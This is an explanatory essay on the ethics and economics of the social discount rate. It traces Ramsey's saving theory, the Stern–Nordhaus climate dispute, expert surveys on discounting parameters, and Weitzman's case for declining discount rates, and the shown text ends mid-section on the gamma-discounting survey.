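# The social discount rate debate: Ramsey, Stern versus Nordhaus, and declining discount rates

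## What is a social discount rate, and why did Ramsey reject pure time preference?

A social discount rate is the yearly rate, after inflation, at which a government marks down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. Treasuries need one when a project's costs and benefits fall in different years, as with a railway, a flood barrier or a cut in carbon emissions. The longer the gap, the more the choice of rate matters. In climate policy, where people pay now for benefits that arrive over a century or more, this technical question in public finance became a dispute about ethics, with the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus on opposite sides. Much of the dispute goes back to *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), by the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey.

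Suppose a sea wall costs £20 million today and will prevent £100 million of damage fifty years from now. At a discount rate of 4% a year, that £100 million is worth 100/(1.04)⁵⁰, or about £14 million, today. This is its present value, and it is less than the cost of the wall. At 1% the present value is £61 million, about three times the cost. The discount factor is the present value of a single unit received at a given date, so at fifty years it is 0.14 at a 4% rate and 0.61 at 1%. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, the American economist Kenneth Arrow (1995) pointed out that the United States government had used 10% for twenty years. At that rate the present value of the £100 million is less than £1 million.

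### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually derive the rate by imagining a benevolent planner who adds up well-being over time, the approach that the philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out in *Discounting for Public Policy* (2017). Let U(c) be the well-being a person gets from consuming an amount c in a year. The planner wants to make this sum as large as possible:

U(c₀) + U(c₁)/(1 + δ) + U(c₂)/(1 + δ)² + …

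Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which well-being itself counts for less because it comes later. Now take one pound out of this year's consumption and invest it at a return r. The loss today is U′(c₀), the marginal utility of consumption, meaning the well-being an extra pound brings at this year's standard of living. Next year people have 1 + r more pounds, each worth U′(c₁) to them, and the planner marks the total down by 1 + δ. The swap breaks even when

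U′(c₀) = (1 + r) × U′(c₁)/(1 + δ).

If consumption per person grows at a rate g, next year's people are a little richer and an extra pound does a little less for them. How much less depends on the elasticity of marginal utility, η: a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra pound by about η%. With η = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra pound to them; with η = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. So U′(c₁) is below U′(c₀) by a proportion of about ηg, and to a close approximation the break-even return is

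r = δ + ηg.

This is the Ramsey rule, and it separates two reasons for discounting. A planner with a positive δ gives later people less weight. The term ηg reflects that later people will probably be richer. Even a planner who cares about everyone equally would want the rich to gain more than a pound for each pound taken from the poor. The discount rate can therefore be positive even when δ is zero. With η = 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, for example, it is 3%. If people expected consumption to fall, ηg would turn negative, and the same impartial planner would value a future pound above a present one.

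Arrow thought the second term fairly uncontroversial, at least in principle (its size is another matter). The moral dispute has mostly been about δ.

### Ramsey's theory of saving

Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He imagined a community that lasts forever, with constant population and tastes, where enjoyments at different dates can be added together and no war or earthquake destroys its savings. He would not discount later enjoyments because, he wrote, the practice is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

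Ramsey gave no argument beyond that clause. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already given a fuller one, writing that the time at which someone lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness from the universal point of view" (quoted by the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, 2019). The economists Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod agreed. Pigou attributed pure time preference to a defect in our "telescopic faculty", and Harrod called it a polite name for rapacity.

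Some arguments against pure time preference go beyond the appeal to impartiality. Greaves describes a case in which Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else would be affected. A planner with a positive δ may still rank the later life as the worse outcome. If the planner also applies δ to the past, a death in 1600 counts as a graver loss than a death today, which is hard to believe.

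Ramsey's refusal to discount created a technical problem. The sum of undiscounted enjoyment over an endless future is usually infinite, and a planner cannot pick the larger of two infinite totals. Ramsey therefore assumed that enjoyment has a ceiling, which he called Bliss, or B. He added up the shortfall of enjoyment, U, from Bliss over time, B − U, and looked for the plan that makes this total smallest. If a community reaches Bliss, or approaches it fast enough, the total is finite, so such plans can be compared.

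The resulting rule is that the rate of saving, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption (u), should equal Bliss (B) minus the present rate of enjoyment (U). John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a short explanation. Suppose the nation is saving £z a year and decides to spend one pound more. It will reach every later stage of its progress 1/z of a year late, so it swaps 1/z of a year at Bliss for 1/z of a year at its present standard, a loss of (B − U)/z. The gain is the marginal utility of the pound, u. On the best plan the gain and the loss are equal, so z × u = B − U. The rate of interest does not appear in the rule, which Ramsey thought its most remarkable feature.

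Ramsey illustrated his saving rule with a family on £500 a year, using made-up utilities of 3 for an income of £200, 5 for £500, and 8 (Bliss) for £5,000. The family should save £300 and live on £200. At that level, it is 5 units short of Bliss and an extra pound adds about one-sixtieth of a unit. The £300 saved times 1/60 equals that 5-unit shortfall. Ramsey admitted that this amount of saving is "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". He noted several factors that might change the answer, including population growth, which is a reason to save more, and inventions, which could justify saving more or less. But he did not treat the high figure as a reason to give up impartiality.

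Later in the paper, Ramsey does allow a discount rate, δ. His example is about three-quarters of one per cent a year, at which well-being a century away counts for roughly half as much as well-being now. He kept δ constant because, with a higher rate for the first fifty years, his own generation and the people alive in 2000 would disagree about how to weigh the year 2000 against 2050. If δ is below the return on capital, the community still moves towards Bliss. If it is above, consumption falls towards bare subsistence as people run down their capital and borrow what they can.

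Ramsey had seemed to discount the future himself in 1925, when he told the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, that the world will one day cool and everything die, but that the "present value at compound interest is almost nothing". Arrow took this to show that Ramsey, "in a less moral mode", accepted discounting. In *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), Dasgupta prefers the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that the talk was about Ramsey's personal discount rate and the paper about society's. Akao's reading fits the talk better, since Ramsey was describing what he called "my picture of the world".

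### Can anyone rank endless futures impartially?

The Bliss device works in Ramsey's own model, but not in every model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example due to the mathematician David Gale, in which a cake that neither grows nor rots must be divided among infinitely many generations. Because an extra slice matters less to those who already have more, the planner can improve any unequal division by making it more equal. But the only equal division gives everybody nothing, which is the worst division of all, so there is no best plan.

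The economist Tjalling Koopmans, and after him Peter Diamond, showed that a planner who scores every endless stream of well-being cannot treat all generations equally if the scoring meets two conditions. Streams that barely differ must get scores that barely differ, and a stream that is better than another for some generation and worse for none must score higher. Any such scoring has to favour earlier generations somewhere. Koopmans wrote in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that an endless future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". He said this with some regret, because his own ethical preference was for neutrality between generations.

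Arrow called the result a "crushing answer" to Ramsey and his allies, and restated it with little mathematics. In his example, all goods perish immediately, so nobody can save, but the first generation gets a single chance to invest. Each unit it gives up yields a small extra amount for every later generation, forever. Without time preference, a finite loss to the first generation always produces an infinite total gain, so it ought to give up more, however much it has already given up.

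One way to resist is to accept an incomplete ranking. Under the overtaking criterion, which Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker developed in the 1960s, one stream beats another if, from some date on, its running total is never lower. This treats generations alike and avoids infinite sums, but it cannot rank every pair of streams. The HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* compares 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, … with 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, …. The lead changes every period, for ever, so neither stream beats the other. Others reject the first of the two conditions, or reply that humanity will not last for ever and that ethics for the actual world can proceed without solving puzzles about infinity.

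The most practically important reply, which Greaves takes from Dasgupta, is that even if the theorems rule out a δ of exactly zero, any positive δ satisfies them, including 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year. So Koopmans's result is a real difficulty for Ramsey's principle, but it gives almost no support to an economist who wants a δ of 1% or 3%.

### How much saving is too much?

Arrow's second argument does bear on the size of δ. Any proposed discount rate implies an answer to Ramsey's question of how much a nation should save, and Arrow reasoned that the rate is too low if the implied saving is implausibly high.

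The calculation is short in a simple economy where capital always earns the same return r and output is just r times the capital stock. By the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, so on the best plan consumption grows at g = (r − δ)/η. Capital has to grow at that same rate: if it grew more slowly, people would eventually use it up, and if it grew faster, they would be piling up wealth that nobody ever enjoys. When people save a share s of their income, capital grows at s × r. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

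s = (r − δ)/(ηr).

With a return of 4% the optimal shares come out as follows.

| δ | η | Share of income to save |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 49% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3% | 1 | 25% |

Arrow worked with the case in the top row, where δ is zero and the share saved is 1/η. He called saving two-thirds of income an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concluded, very tentatively, that δ should be about 1%. With his η of 1.5 and growth of between 1.2% and 2% a year, the social discount rate is then between just under 3% and 4%. It is less clear that raising δ to 1% meets his objection, because people in this simple economy would still save half their income. Leaving δ at 0.1% and raising η to 2 would give about the same saving rate.

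Dasgupta used this kind of argument against the Stern Review, the 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government. The Review used δ = 0.1% and η = 1. In *Accounting for well-being* (2006), he put those values into the simple economy with a 4% return and got a saving ratio of 97.5%. He compared this with an actual British ratio of about 15% and called the result "patently absurd". He blamed η = 1, which in his view shows too little concern for equality, because a planner with that value will impoverish the present for the sake of descendants who are already going to be much richer. He had "little problem" with δ = 0.1%, and agreed with the Review that we should not discount people's well-being merely because they live later. In his later encyclopedia entry, he extends the criticism to δ. He repeats the exercise with a 5% return, gets 98%, and cites Koopmans's warning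 against setting δ at or near zero without first checking how it affects the distribution of well-being across generations.

Kathryn Smith (2009), in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, traced the 97.5% saving rate to the assumption that capital never suffers diminishing returns. In that simple economy, each extra machine adds as much output as the first, so the return to saving never falls and the optimal saving rate is equally high for every generation. The model also leaves out technical progress, which would make later generations richer even if earlier ones saved nothing for them. In the standard growth model, which includes both diminishing returns and technical progress, the optimal long-run saving rate cannot exceed capital's share of national income, usually around 30%. Smith then ran Stern's values through DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. Optimal saving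 never rose above 32%, or above 26% with η = 2. For the year 2155, it was 26% with Stern's original values and 21% with Nordhaus's.

That is a strong answer to the claim that Stern's δ and η lead to absurd advice in the world we live in. It would not have satisfied Arrow, who held that a sound set of ethical preferences should give acceptable answers in any physically possible economy. His standard is very demanding, and a finance ministry choosing a rate has no obvious need to meet it. Asheim and Buchholz offer a more general reply. They show that for several kinds of economy, a planner with δ = 0 can arrive at any efficient path on which consumption never falls, given a suitable utility function. Impartiality therefore need not demand extreme sacrifice from the present. But a planner who picks η to get a tolerable saving rate is letting intuitions about sacrifice influence the discount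 rate through η instead of δ.

### Duties to those near us, and the chance of extinction

Arrow's claim was about what morality can require of a particular generation, and he did not think that future people matter less from a neutral standpoint. Drawing on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he argued that people may give extra weight to themselves and those close to them, as parents do when they spend money on their own children that would do more good elsewhere. Likewise, a generation could give full weight to its own well-being and some lower weight to that of all later generations.

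By itself, favouring our own generation gives everyone who comes after us the same lower weight, so it provides no reason to value the year 2300 below the year 2200. Arrow reached a steady yearly rate by adding that no generation controls its successors. Each generation decides what to pass on, knowing that the next will also favour itself, and the resulting path is roughly the one a constant discount rate would produce. But this is a prediction about how generations that favour themselves will behave. A planner who wants to know which outcome is better can accept it and still set δ at zero.

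Greaves reports a related argument from critics including Derek Parfit and Simon Caney. One can value future well-being as much as our own without accepting a duty to maximise the total. The permission to favour one's own then belongs among the rules about what people must do, and including it in δ confuses it with a claim about value. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’*, defends a version of Arrow's idea that he calls discounting for kinship, on which we have stronger reasons to care for generations nearer to us. He grants that it has apparent limitations but argues that they largely disappear in decisions that concern the global community as a whole. Kinship weakens with each generation, so it fits a gradual decline better than Arrow's single step, but it is much harder to see how to derive a particular percentage from it.

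The risk of human extinction is a reason for a positive δ that involves no favouritism, and even Sidgwick accepted it. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that everyone will die, there is about a 90% chance that anyone will be alive in a century to benefit. A planner who maximises expected well-being should therefore multiply a benefit in a century by 0.9, as if δ were 0.1%. Greaves notes that Stern's δ allows for extinction and contains no pure time preference. Extinction risk also helps with Koopmans's problem. Graciela Chichilnisky, with Hammond and Stern (2018), showed that if extinction comes at a random date, a planner can give everyone's well-being equal weight and still have a coherent sum to maximise.

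However, extinction risk can justify a δ only as large as the estimated risk. If the 3% that Nordhaus used in the 1990s represented only the annual risk of extinction, humanity would have about a one in twenty chance of surviving another hundred years, so a δ that large needs some other justification.

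## Why did Stern and Nordhaus reach such different conclusions about climate policy?

When the Stern Review came out in October 2006, most economists who modelled climate change favoured small cuts in emissions at first and much deeper ones later. The Review called for deep cuts immediately. It estimated that unchecked warming would be equivalent to losing at least 5% of world income every year, forever, or 20% or more if a broader range of risks was counted. It estimated that strong action would cost about 1% of world income a year.

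The damage figures already depend on a discount rate, because the model that produces them converts centuries of uncertain losses into one steady annual loss. Stern set δ at 0.1%, only to allow for the risk of human extinction. With η = 1 and growth of 1.3% a year, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2. If growth is 1.5% a year, his values give 4.5%, the long-term rate that *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) attributes to him.

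Damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's discount rate of 1.4%, but only about $12,300 at Nordhaus's 4.5%. Stern's rate would therefore justify paying twenty times as much to prevent it. Pure time preference (δ) accounts for only 1.4 of the 3.1 percentage points between the two rates, although people often describe it as the source of the disagreement. The rest comes from ηg, mostly because Nordhaus uses a higher η.

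In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2007) showed how the discount rate alone can determine whether climate policy is worth its cost. In his example, the world gives up 1% of its income now to prevent a loss of 5% of its income a century from now. If income grows at g and the discount rate is r, each dollar of cost brings 5 × e^(100(g − r)) dollars of benefit. With Stern's values, the benefit is 4.5 times the cost. Weitzman guessed that most economists would prefer a "trio of twos", with δ and g at 2% and η at 2. The discount rate is then 6%, and the benefit is about a tenth of the cost.

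The Stern Review reached a different conclusion from Nordhaus in large part because it set η = 1. By the Ramsey rule, r − g equals δ + (η − 1)g, so when η is 1 the growth terms cancel and only δ remains. Because the Review also set δ close to zero, losing 5% of income in a century counts for nearly as much as losing 5% today, however rich people have become.

Critics objected to more than the Review's discounting. Tol and Yohe (2006) argued that it counted risk twice and assumed that societies would stay equally vulnerable to climate change for two centuries or more. Weitzman noted that other economists usually put damage a century away at 0% to 3% of income, and he thought the Review's estimate of the cost of action might be too low by a factor of two or more. These objections are serious, but in Weitzman's calculation, switching from Stern's values to the trio of twos changes the benefit-cost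 ratio almost fifty-fold.

### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that the case for extreme immediate action rests on a near-zero δ combined with a particular η. He tested this with his DICE model. Under his own assumptions, the best policy was a carbon price of $35 per ton of carbon in 2015 (roughly $10 per ton of carbon dioxide). With Stern's δ and η, the price rose to $360 per ton of carbon (nearly $100 per ton of carbon dioxide).

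In a third run, Nordhaus kept δ near zero but raised η until the return on capital in the model again matched the returns that investors earn. The best policy went back to roughly what it had been in the first run, because the Ramsey rule gives the same discount rate in both cases. With growth of 2% a year, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7 give a rate of 5.5%, as do his original δ of 1.5% and η of 2. So a planner can give every generation's well-being equal weight and still favour a modest carbon price, provided that later generations will be richer.

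Nordhaus also imagined that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will lower world consumption by 0.1% from 2200 onwards, forever. He calculated that, on the Review's assumptions, it would be worth giving up 56% of a year's world consumption today to remove the wrinkle. Under those assumptions, a fixed share of income loses only 0.1% of its present value with each year of delay, so the endless small losses add up to a very large total.

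A defender of Stern could accept part of this. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about another thousand years, and 0.1% of consumption over a thousand years adds up to a whole year's consumption. It is harder to accept that people in 2006 should give up more than half a year's consumption to spare people in 2200 a loss they would barely notice. At the Review's growth rate, people in 2200 would be about twelve times as rich. This counts against η = 1, much as Dasgupta's objection about saving did, but has less force against a low δ.

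### Should the market set the rate?

Nordhaus also had a positive argument for his values of δ and η. Governments can invest in many things besides the climate, and if they accept a low return on emission cuts, they pass over better investments. Over a century, $1 grows to $339 at 6% a year but only to $4 at 1.4%, so on this argument a government that cares about its descendants should choose the higher return. Economists call this the descriptive approach, in which δ and η have to fit the returns observed in markets. Stern took the prescriptive approach, in which an analyst chooses δ and η by ethical argument.

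One defence of the descriptive approach, that market returns show how much people care about the future, is weak. Stern (2013) pointed out in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change* that markets deal mostly with individuals' decisions over fairly short periods, perhaps two or three decades for a mortgage and four or five for a pension. No large market exists for collective decisions over a century or two. A woman who borrows at 5% to buy a house shows something about how she weighs her forties against her sixties, but very little about how she weighs her own life against a stranger's in 2150.

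The argument from better investments relies on the fact that capital earns more elsewhere, not on savers' views about 2150. But it also assumes that somebody will make the alternative investment and that several generations in a row will leave the proceeds invested. Otherwise, the people of 2150 get neither the $339 nor the stable climate.

Stern raised two further problems. First, severe climate change could destroy capital and push long-run returns below zero, so past returns may be a poor guide. Second, money may not buy back what people have lost. Each good has its own discount rate, and the rates for two goods differ by the rate at which their relative price changes. If analysts discount ordinary consumption at 4% a year, and growing scarcity raises the relative price of natural environments by 5% a year, they should discount the environment at about minus 1%. A unit of it is then worth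 more in the future than it is now. Applying 4% to everything without accounting for the rising price will badly undervalue the environment.

Even someone who accepts the descriptive approach must choose which market rate to use. The 6% comes from risky assets such as shares. Stern thought that if a market rate had to be used, the closest match was the return on long-term government bonds, because most models of social welfare already deal with risk separately. He put that return at about 1.5% after inflation over fifty years in Britain and the United States. Drupp and colleagues cite a global average of 1.8% for bonds since 1900. Market evidence alone can therefore lead to a rate very close to Stern's 1.4%, and the choice between shares and bonds matters about as much as the choice between an ethical and a market-based approach.

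### May an adviser choose the ethics?

Many critics also thought that Stern had no right to impose a moral view. Weitzman called the near-zero δ "a decidedly minority paternalistic view", since it overrides the preference for the present that people show in their everyday saving. Nordhaus accused the Review of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". The economists Beckerman and Hepburn argued in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* that the Review ignored agent-relative ethics, the tradition to which Arrow's case for favouring one's own generation belongs. They traced this tradition to David Hume and thought that it probably matches public attitudes around the world.

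Stern answered the first complaint by arguing that a market rate has moral consequences too. Discounting at 6%, he wrote, comes close to saying "forget about issues concerning 100 years or more from now", and an economist who recommends that has taken an ethical position whether or not he admits it. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the economist should take Stern's position instead, so Beckerman and Hepburn's objection still stands. An adviser to a democratic government has some reason to take account of what the public thinks, or at least to show ministers how the advice changes under other defensible values. Weitzman complained that the original Review didn't test other values properly. He said it added a "halfhearted" test afterwards and treated the results as reassuring, when he thought they showed how much the conclusions depended on low rates.

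### Catastrophe as the main issue

Stern came to think that the argument about discount rates was a distraction. Cost-benefit analysis works well for a bridge or a reservoir, which leaves the economy's overall growth largely unchanged. Climate policy can alter that growth, so the discount rate depends on which policy the world chooses. If warming made people poorer, the rate could even turn negative. Stern wrote that anyone who speaks of a single constant discount rate for climate change "should go to the bottom of the class". He wanted governments to compare whole emissions paths and their dangers first, and then work out prices and discount rates. *Why Economic Analysis Supports Strong Action on Climate Change* (Dietz and Stern, 2008) had already rejected the idea that scientists and environmentalists favoured strong action while economic analysis weighed against it.

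Weitzman reached a similar view, though he was sceptical of the Review's formal analysis. He believed its informal warnings about extreme outcomes might justify some of its conclusions. He thought spending on climate policy was best understood as insurance against a small chance of ruin, for which ordinary savings could hardly compensate.

A hypothetical example shows how much a small risk of catastrophe can matter. Suppose people a century from now will be four times as rich as we are. With Nordhaus's η = 2, an extra dollar will do them one-sixteenth as much good as it does us. Discounting that benefit for a century at his pure time preference rate, δ = 1.5%, gives a discount factor of about 0.014. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that a climate disaster leaves people with a tenth of today's consumption, in which case an extra dollar would do 100 times as much good as it does now. The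 expected benefit is then 0.99 × 1/16 + 0.01 × 100, or about 1.06, and the discount factor rises to 0.24. This is almost the same as the factor given by Stern's 1.4% discount rate, with δ still at 1.5%.

In the example, the higher η that made Nordhaus's policy cautious also gives the unlikely disaster more weight. This effect depends on the probability I chose, and it would have vanished at one in a million.

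The odds of rare climate disasters are very hard to estimate, so Weitzman wanted research on such disasters to become a priority. The argument for cutting emissions as insurance also works only if the cuts reduce the chance of disaster or the harm it does.

### What other experts recommend

Stern and Nordhaus were so prominent that it was hard to tell how many of their colleagues agreed with either of them. Weitzman had surveyed economists in 2001, but he asked only for a rate and not for the reasons behind it. In 2014 Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. They asked each for δ, η, future growth and the riskless interest rate, and then separately for a recommended social discount rate and the range they could accept. They received 197 usable responses, 185 of which included numbers.

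The experts' recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. Of the experts, 77% could accept 2%, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58% of them and Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%. For δ, the most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%, so Stern's view was popular without being a consensus. Most experts (80%) thought that both ethics and market returns should count.

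The comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus because the survey asked for a rate to apply to benefits already adjusted for risk, whereas he matched his model to the returns on risky capital.

Only 36 respondents recommended the rate that their own δ, η and g would give under the simple Ramsey rule. The median rate implied by respondents' values for these parameters was 3%, one percentage point above the median recommendation. Some experts said they went lower because growth is uncertain, and others cited the growing scarcity of environmental goods. Ordinary fluctuations in growth are too small to explain the gap. For the experts who went below the rule, growth would typically have had to vary by about 10 percentage points from year to year, far more than standard estimates. Some of them may have been thinking of the kind of disaster Weitzman described.

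Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers. Of the 46 they found with relevant publications, 29 replied and only 15 gave any numbers. Many disliked reducing the ethics to a few parameters. One philosopher wanted an η of zero for wrongful harms to future generations, such as climate change, and 1.5 for everything else.

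The philosophers' median rate was 2.4%, and all but one of those who gave a range could accept 2%. Their median δ, 0.075%, was lower than the economists', but their median η was higher, at 1.25 compared with 1. Nesje and colleagues then ran a version of DICE with newer climate science and damage estimates to find the best policy under each group's values. The social cost of carbon in the table is the estimated damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide.

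| Values used in DICE | Social cost of carbon, 2020 | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers' median δ and median η | $219 | about 1.4°C |
| Economists' median δ and median η | $227 | about 1.4°C |
| Median of the philosophers' individual runs | $112 | about 1.8°C |
| Median of the economists' individual runs | $130 | about 1.8°C |

The two professions look very similar here, but only ten philosophers gave both parameters, so a real difference could easily go undetected. The method of averaging affects the results more than the profession does. No philosopher held the pair of values in the first row. The third row shows the three philosophers who chose δ = 0 and η = 2. They are stricter about impartiality than Stern, yet their carbon price is about half that of the median economist, for the reason Nordhaus's third run suggested.

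### Where Stern and Nordhaus ended up

In 2013 Stern reported that Nordhaus and Weitzman were both changing their approach as they paid more attention to how large the effects of climate change might be. Stern had moved further from the original argument. He now presented the shift to clean energy as a source of growth and innovation, and warned that talk of sharing burdens led to deadlock.

Nordhaus's later position is clearest in DICE-2023, which he and the economist Lint Barrage described in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (2024). They set δ at 0.1% and η at 0.95, almost exactly Stern's values. With growth of about 2% a year, this gives a riskless rate of 2%, the same as the median in the survey of economists. Barrage and Nordhaus then add 2.5 percentage points for risk, because they assume that risky capital earns 5 points more than safe assets and that climate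 investments carry half that risk. Their discount rate therefore starts at 4.5%. Under their best policy, the social cost of carbon is about $50 per ton in 2020, compared with about $176 at a discount rate of 2%.

So Nordhaus kept a rate close to his old one but gave up the high δ that had supported it. The disagreement is now about the risk premium. Emission cuts resemble shares, and should be discounted at a higher rate, if their largest benefits come in futures where the economy has grown quickly and there is more for warming to damage. If those benefits come mainly in futures that climate change has made poor, the cuts are closer to Weitzman's insurance and the rate should be below 2%.

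## Why might the rate fall over time, and is that hyperbolic discounting?

Suppose a government thinks the right discount rate is either 1% or 7% a year, forever, and that the two are equally likely. Weitzman argued that it should start near the average, 4%, and use lower rates for more distant years, approaching 1%.

His argument depends on averaging discount factors instead of rates. At 1%, a pound in a hundred years is worth 36.8p today. At 7%, it is worth less than a tenth of a penny. If each rate has an even chance of being right, the expected present value is 18.4p, whereas discounting at the mean of the two rates, 4%, gives only 1.8p. The constant rate that gives 18.4p, called the certainty-equivalent rate, is about 1.7%. The table extends an example from *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014). It uses continuous compounding, so the discount factor at rate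 r after t years is e^(−rt). The average rate covers the period from now to the given year, and the forward rate applies to that year alone.

| Year | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Mean factor | Average rate | Forward rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.000001 | 0.068 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

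Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved that in general the forward rate is an average of the possible rates, each weighted in proportion to its probability times its discount factor. In the example, both rates start with half the weight. By year 10 the 1% rate has 65% of it, and by year 100 it has 99.8%. The 7% rate is still just as likely to be the true one, but if it is, anything that happens in a hundred years is worth almost nothing today, so that possibility adds almost nothing to the expected value.

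The result holds only if the uncertainty lasts. If a coin toss chose between 1% and 7% afresh each year, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the certainty-equivalent rate would be 3.96% at every horizon. Weitzman thought the uncertainty about long-run returns was lasting. People a century ago could hardly have imagined computers or aeroplanes, and a century from now unimagined technology may have made growth very fast, or the world may be crowded and polluted and its people disappointed.

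*Discounting the Distant Future* (Newell and Pizer, 2000) used two centuries of American interest rates to test whether changes in the rate persist. It compared a model in which rates wander without returning to a long-run average with one in which they slowly return. Newell and Pizer could not determine from the data which model was right, but the choice greatly affects how quickly the forward rate falls. According to *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2014), the forward rate falls from 4% to 2% within a century in the first model but takes three centuries in the second. The estimated damage from a ton of carbon is $19.50 under the first model, compared with $10.70 at a constant 4%.

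### The survey behind gamma discounting

The 1% and 7% were invented for illustration. To get a realistic spread, Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, collected 2,160 economists' opinions on what real interest rate should be used, all things considered, to discount the expected costs and benefits of projects to limit climate change. He invited rough answers, including a "gut feeling". The replies ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean of about 4% and a standard deviation of about 3%.

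Weitzman noticed that the replies looked like a gamma distribution, a curve that covers only positive numbers and has a long tail to the right. Its advantage is that the average discount factor then has a simple formula. If the mean is m and the standard deviation is s, the factor for year t is

(1 + t·s²/m)^(−m²/s²),

and the forward rate is

m/(1 + t·s²/m).

If everyone agreed, s would be zero and the rate would stay at m forever. With m = 4% and s = 3%, the forward rate is 4% divided by (1 + 0.0225t), which gives 3.3% in year 10, 1.9% in year 50, 1.2% in year 100 and 0.7% in year 200. Weitzman turned this curve into a five-step schedule.

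| Period | Forward rate from the formula | Weitzman's recommended rate |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | 3.9% to 3.6% | 4% |
| Years 6 to 25 | 3.5% to 2.6% | 3% |
| Years 26 to 75 | 2.5% to 1.5% | 2% |
| Years 76 to 300 | 1.5% to 0.5% | 1% |
| After year 300 | 0.5%, falling towards zero | 0% |

The recommended rates are roughly the formula's results rounded to whole percentages. Under the formula, £1 million of damage in 300 years has a present value of about £26,000, compared with £6 at a flat 4%. The curve falls towards zero because a gamma distribution with this spread always gives some weight to rates just above zero, and only those rates matter in the very long run. The far end of the schedule therefore depends on the shape of the distribution near zero, where a survey of this kind provides the least information.

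### Why average present values and not future values?

The economist Christian Gollier found that averaging future values instead of present values makes the rate rise over time. Take a project that costs £1 today and pays £20 in a hundred years. On Weitzman's method, the £20 has an expected present value of £3.69, so the project passes. But if the government invested the £1 elsewhere, after a century it would have £2.72 at a 1% return or £1,097 at a 7% return, an average of £550. The project pays only £20, so it fails on this comparison. £1 grows to £550 in a hundred years at a rate of 6.3%, and over longer periods the equivalent rate climbs towards 7%.

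Economists named this the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. Gollier and Weitzman (2010) resolved it in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, which showed that the two methods agree once the analyst counts well-being instead of pounds. Averaging future values treats a pound in year 100 as equally useful whichever rate turns out to be true. But with η = 1, people will consume about 400 times as much if capital earns 7% for a century as they will if it earns 1%, so an extra pound will do them about one four-hundredth as much good. After weighting the two outcomes for this, the £550 falls to £5.42, well below the project's £20, and the implied discount rate is 1.7% again.

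Averaging present values also assumes that a pound today is worth the same in every scenario. The 2009 working paper showed that this is correct when η = 1, because people then consume the same amount today whatever the return on capital. With other values of η, consumption today differs between scenarios, so the analyst has to weight today's pounds too. This changes the starting rate, but the rate still falls towards the lowest possible one.

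The weighting can matter more than the original averaging. Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, assumed an average return of 6% with a standard deviation of 3%, an η of 3 and a δ of zero. If returns turn out to be low, people with these preferences cut their spending today to provide for their descendants, so a pound today becomes especially valuable in the scenarios where the discount rate is low. The discount factor for year 100 rises to 0.40, compared with 0.002 at a flat 6%. A higher η lowers the discount rate in this model, whereas it raises the rate in the ordinary Ramsey rule with positive growth. Weitzman did not expect a more realistic model to produce such strong results.

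The joint solution relies on the very artificial assumption that the true return becomes known right after the decision and never changes again. Gollier (2016) later argued in *Gamma discounters are short-termist* that no standard social preference supports Weitzman's averaging rule in general. So the two-rate example is good evidence that lasting uncertainty can lower the rate, but much weaker evidence for any particular schedule of rates.

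### Were the economists forecasting or judging?

Another objection, which Freeman and Groom (2014) raised in *Positively gamma discounting*, is that the economists surveyed could have understood the question in two ways. They could have given a forecast of market returns, because the question used the words "interest rate", or an ethical opinion about future generations, because it mentioned climate change.

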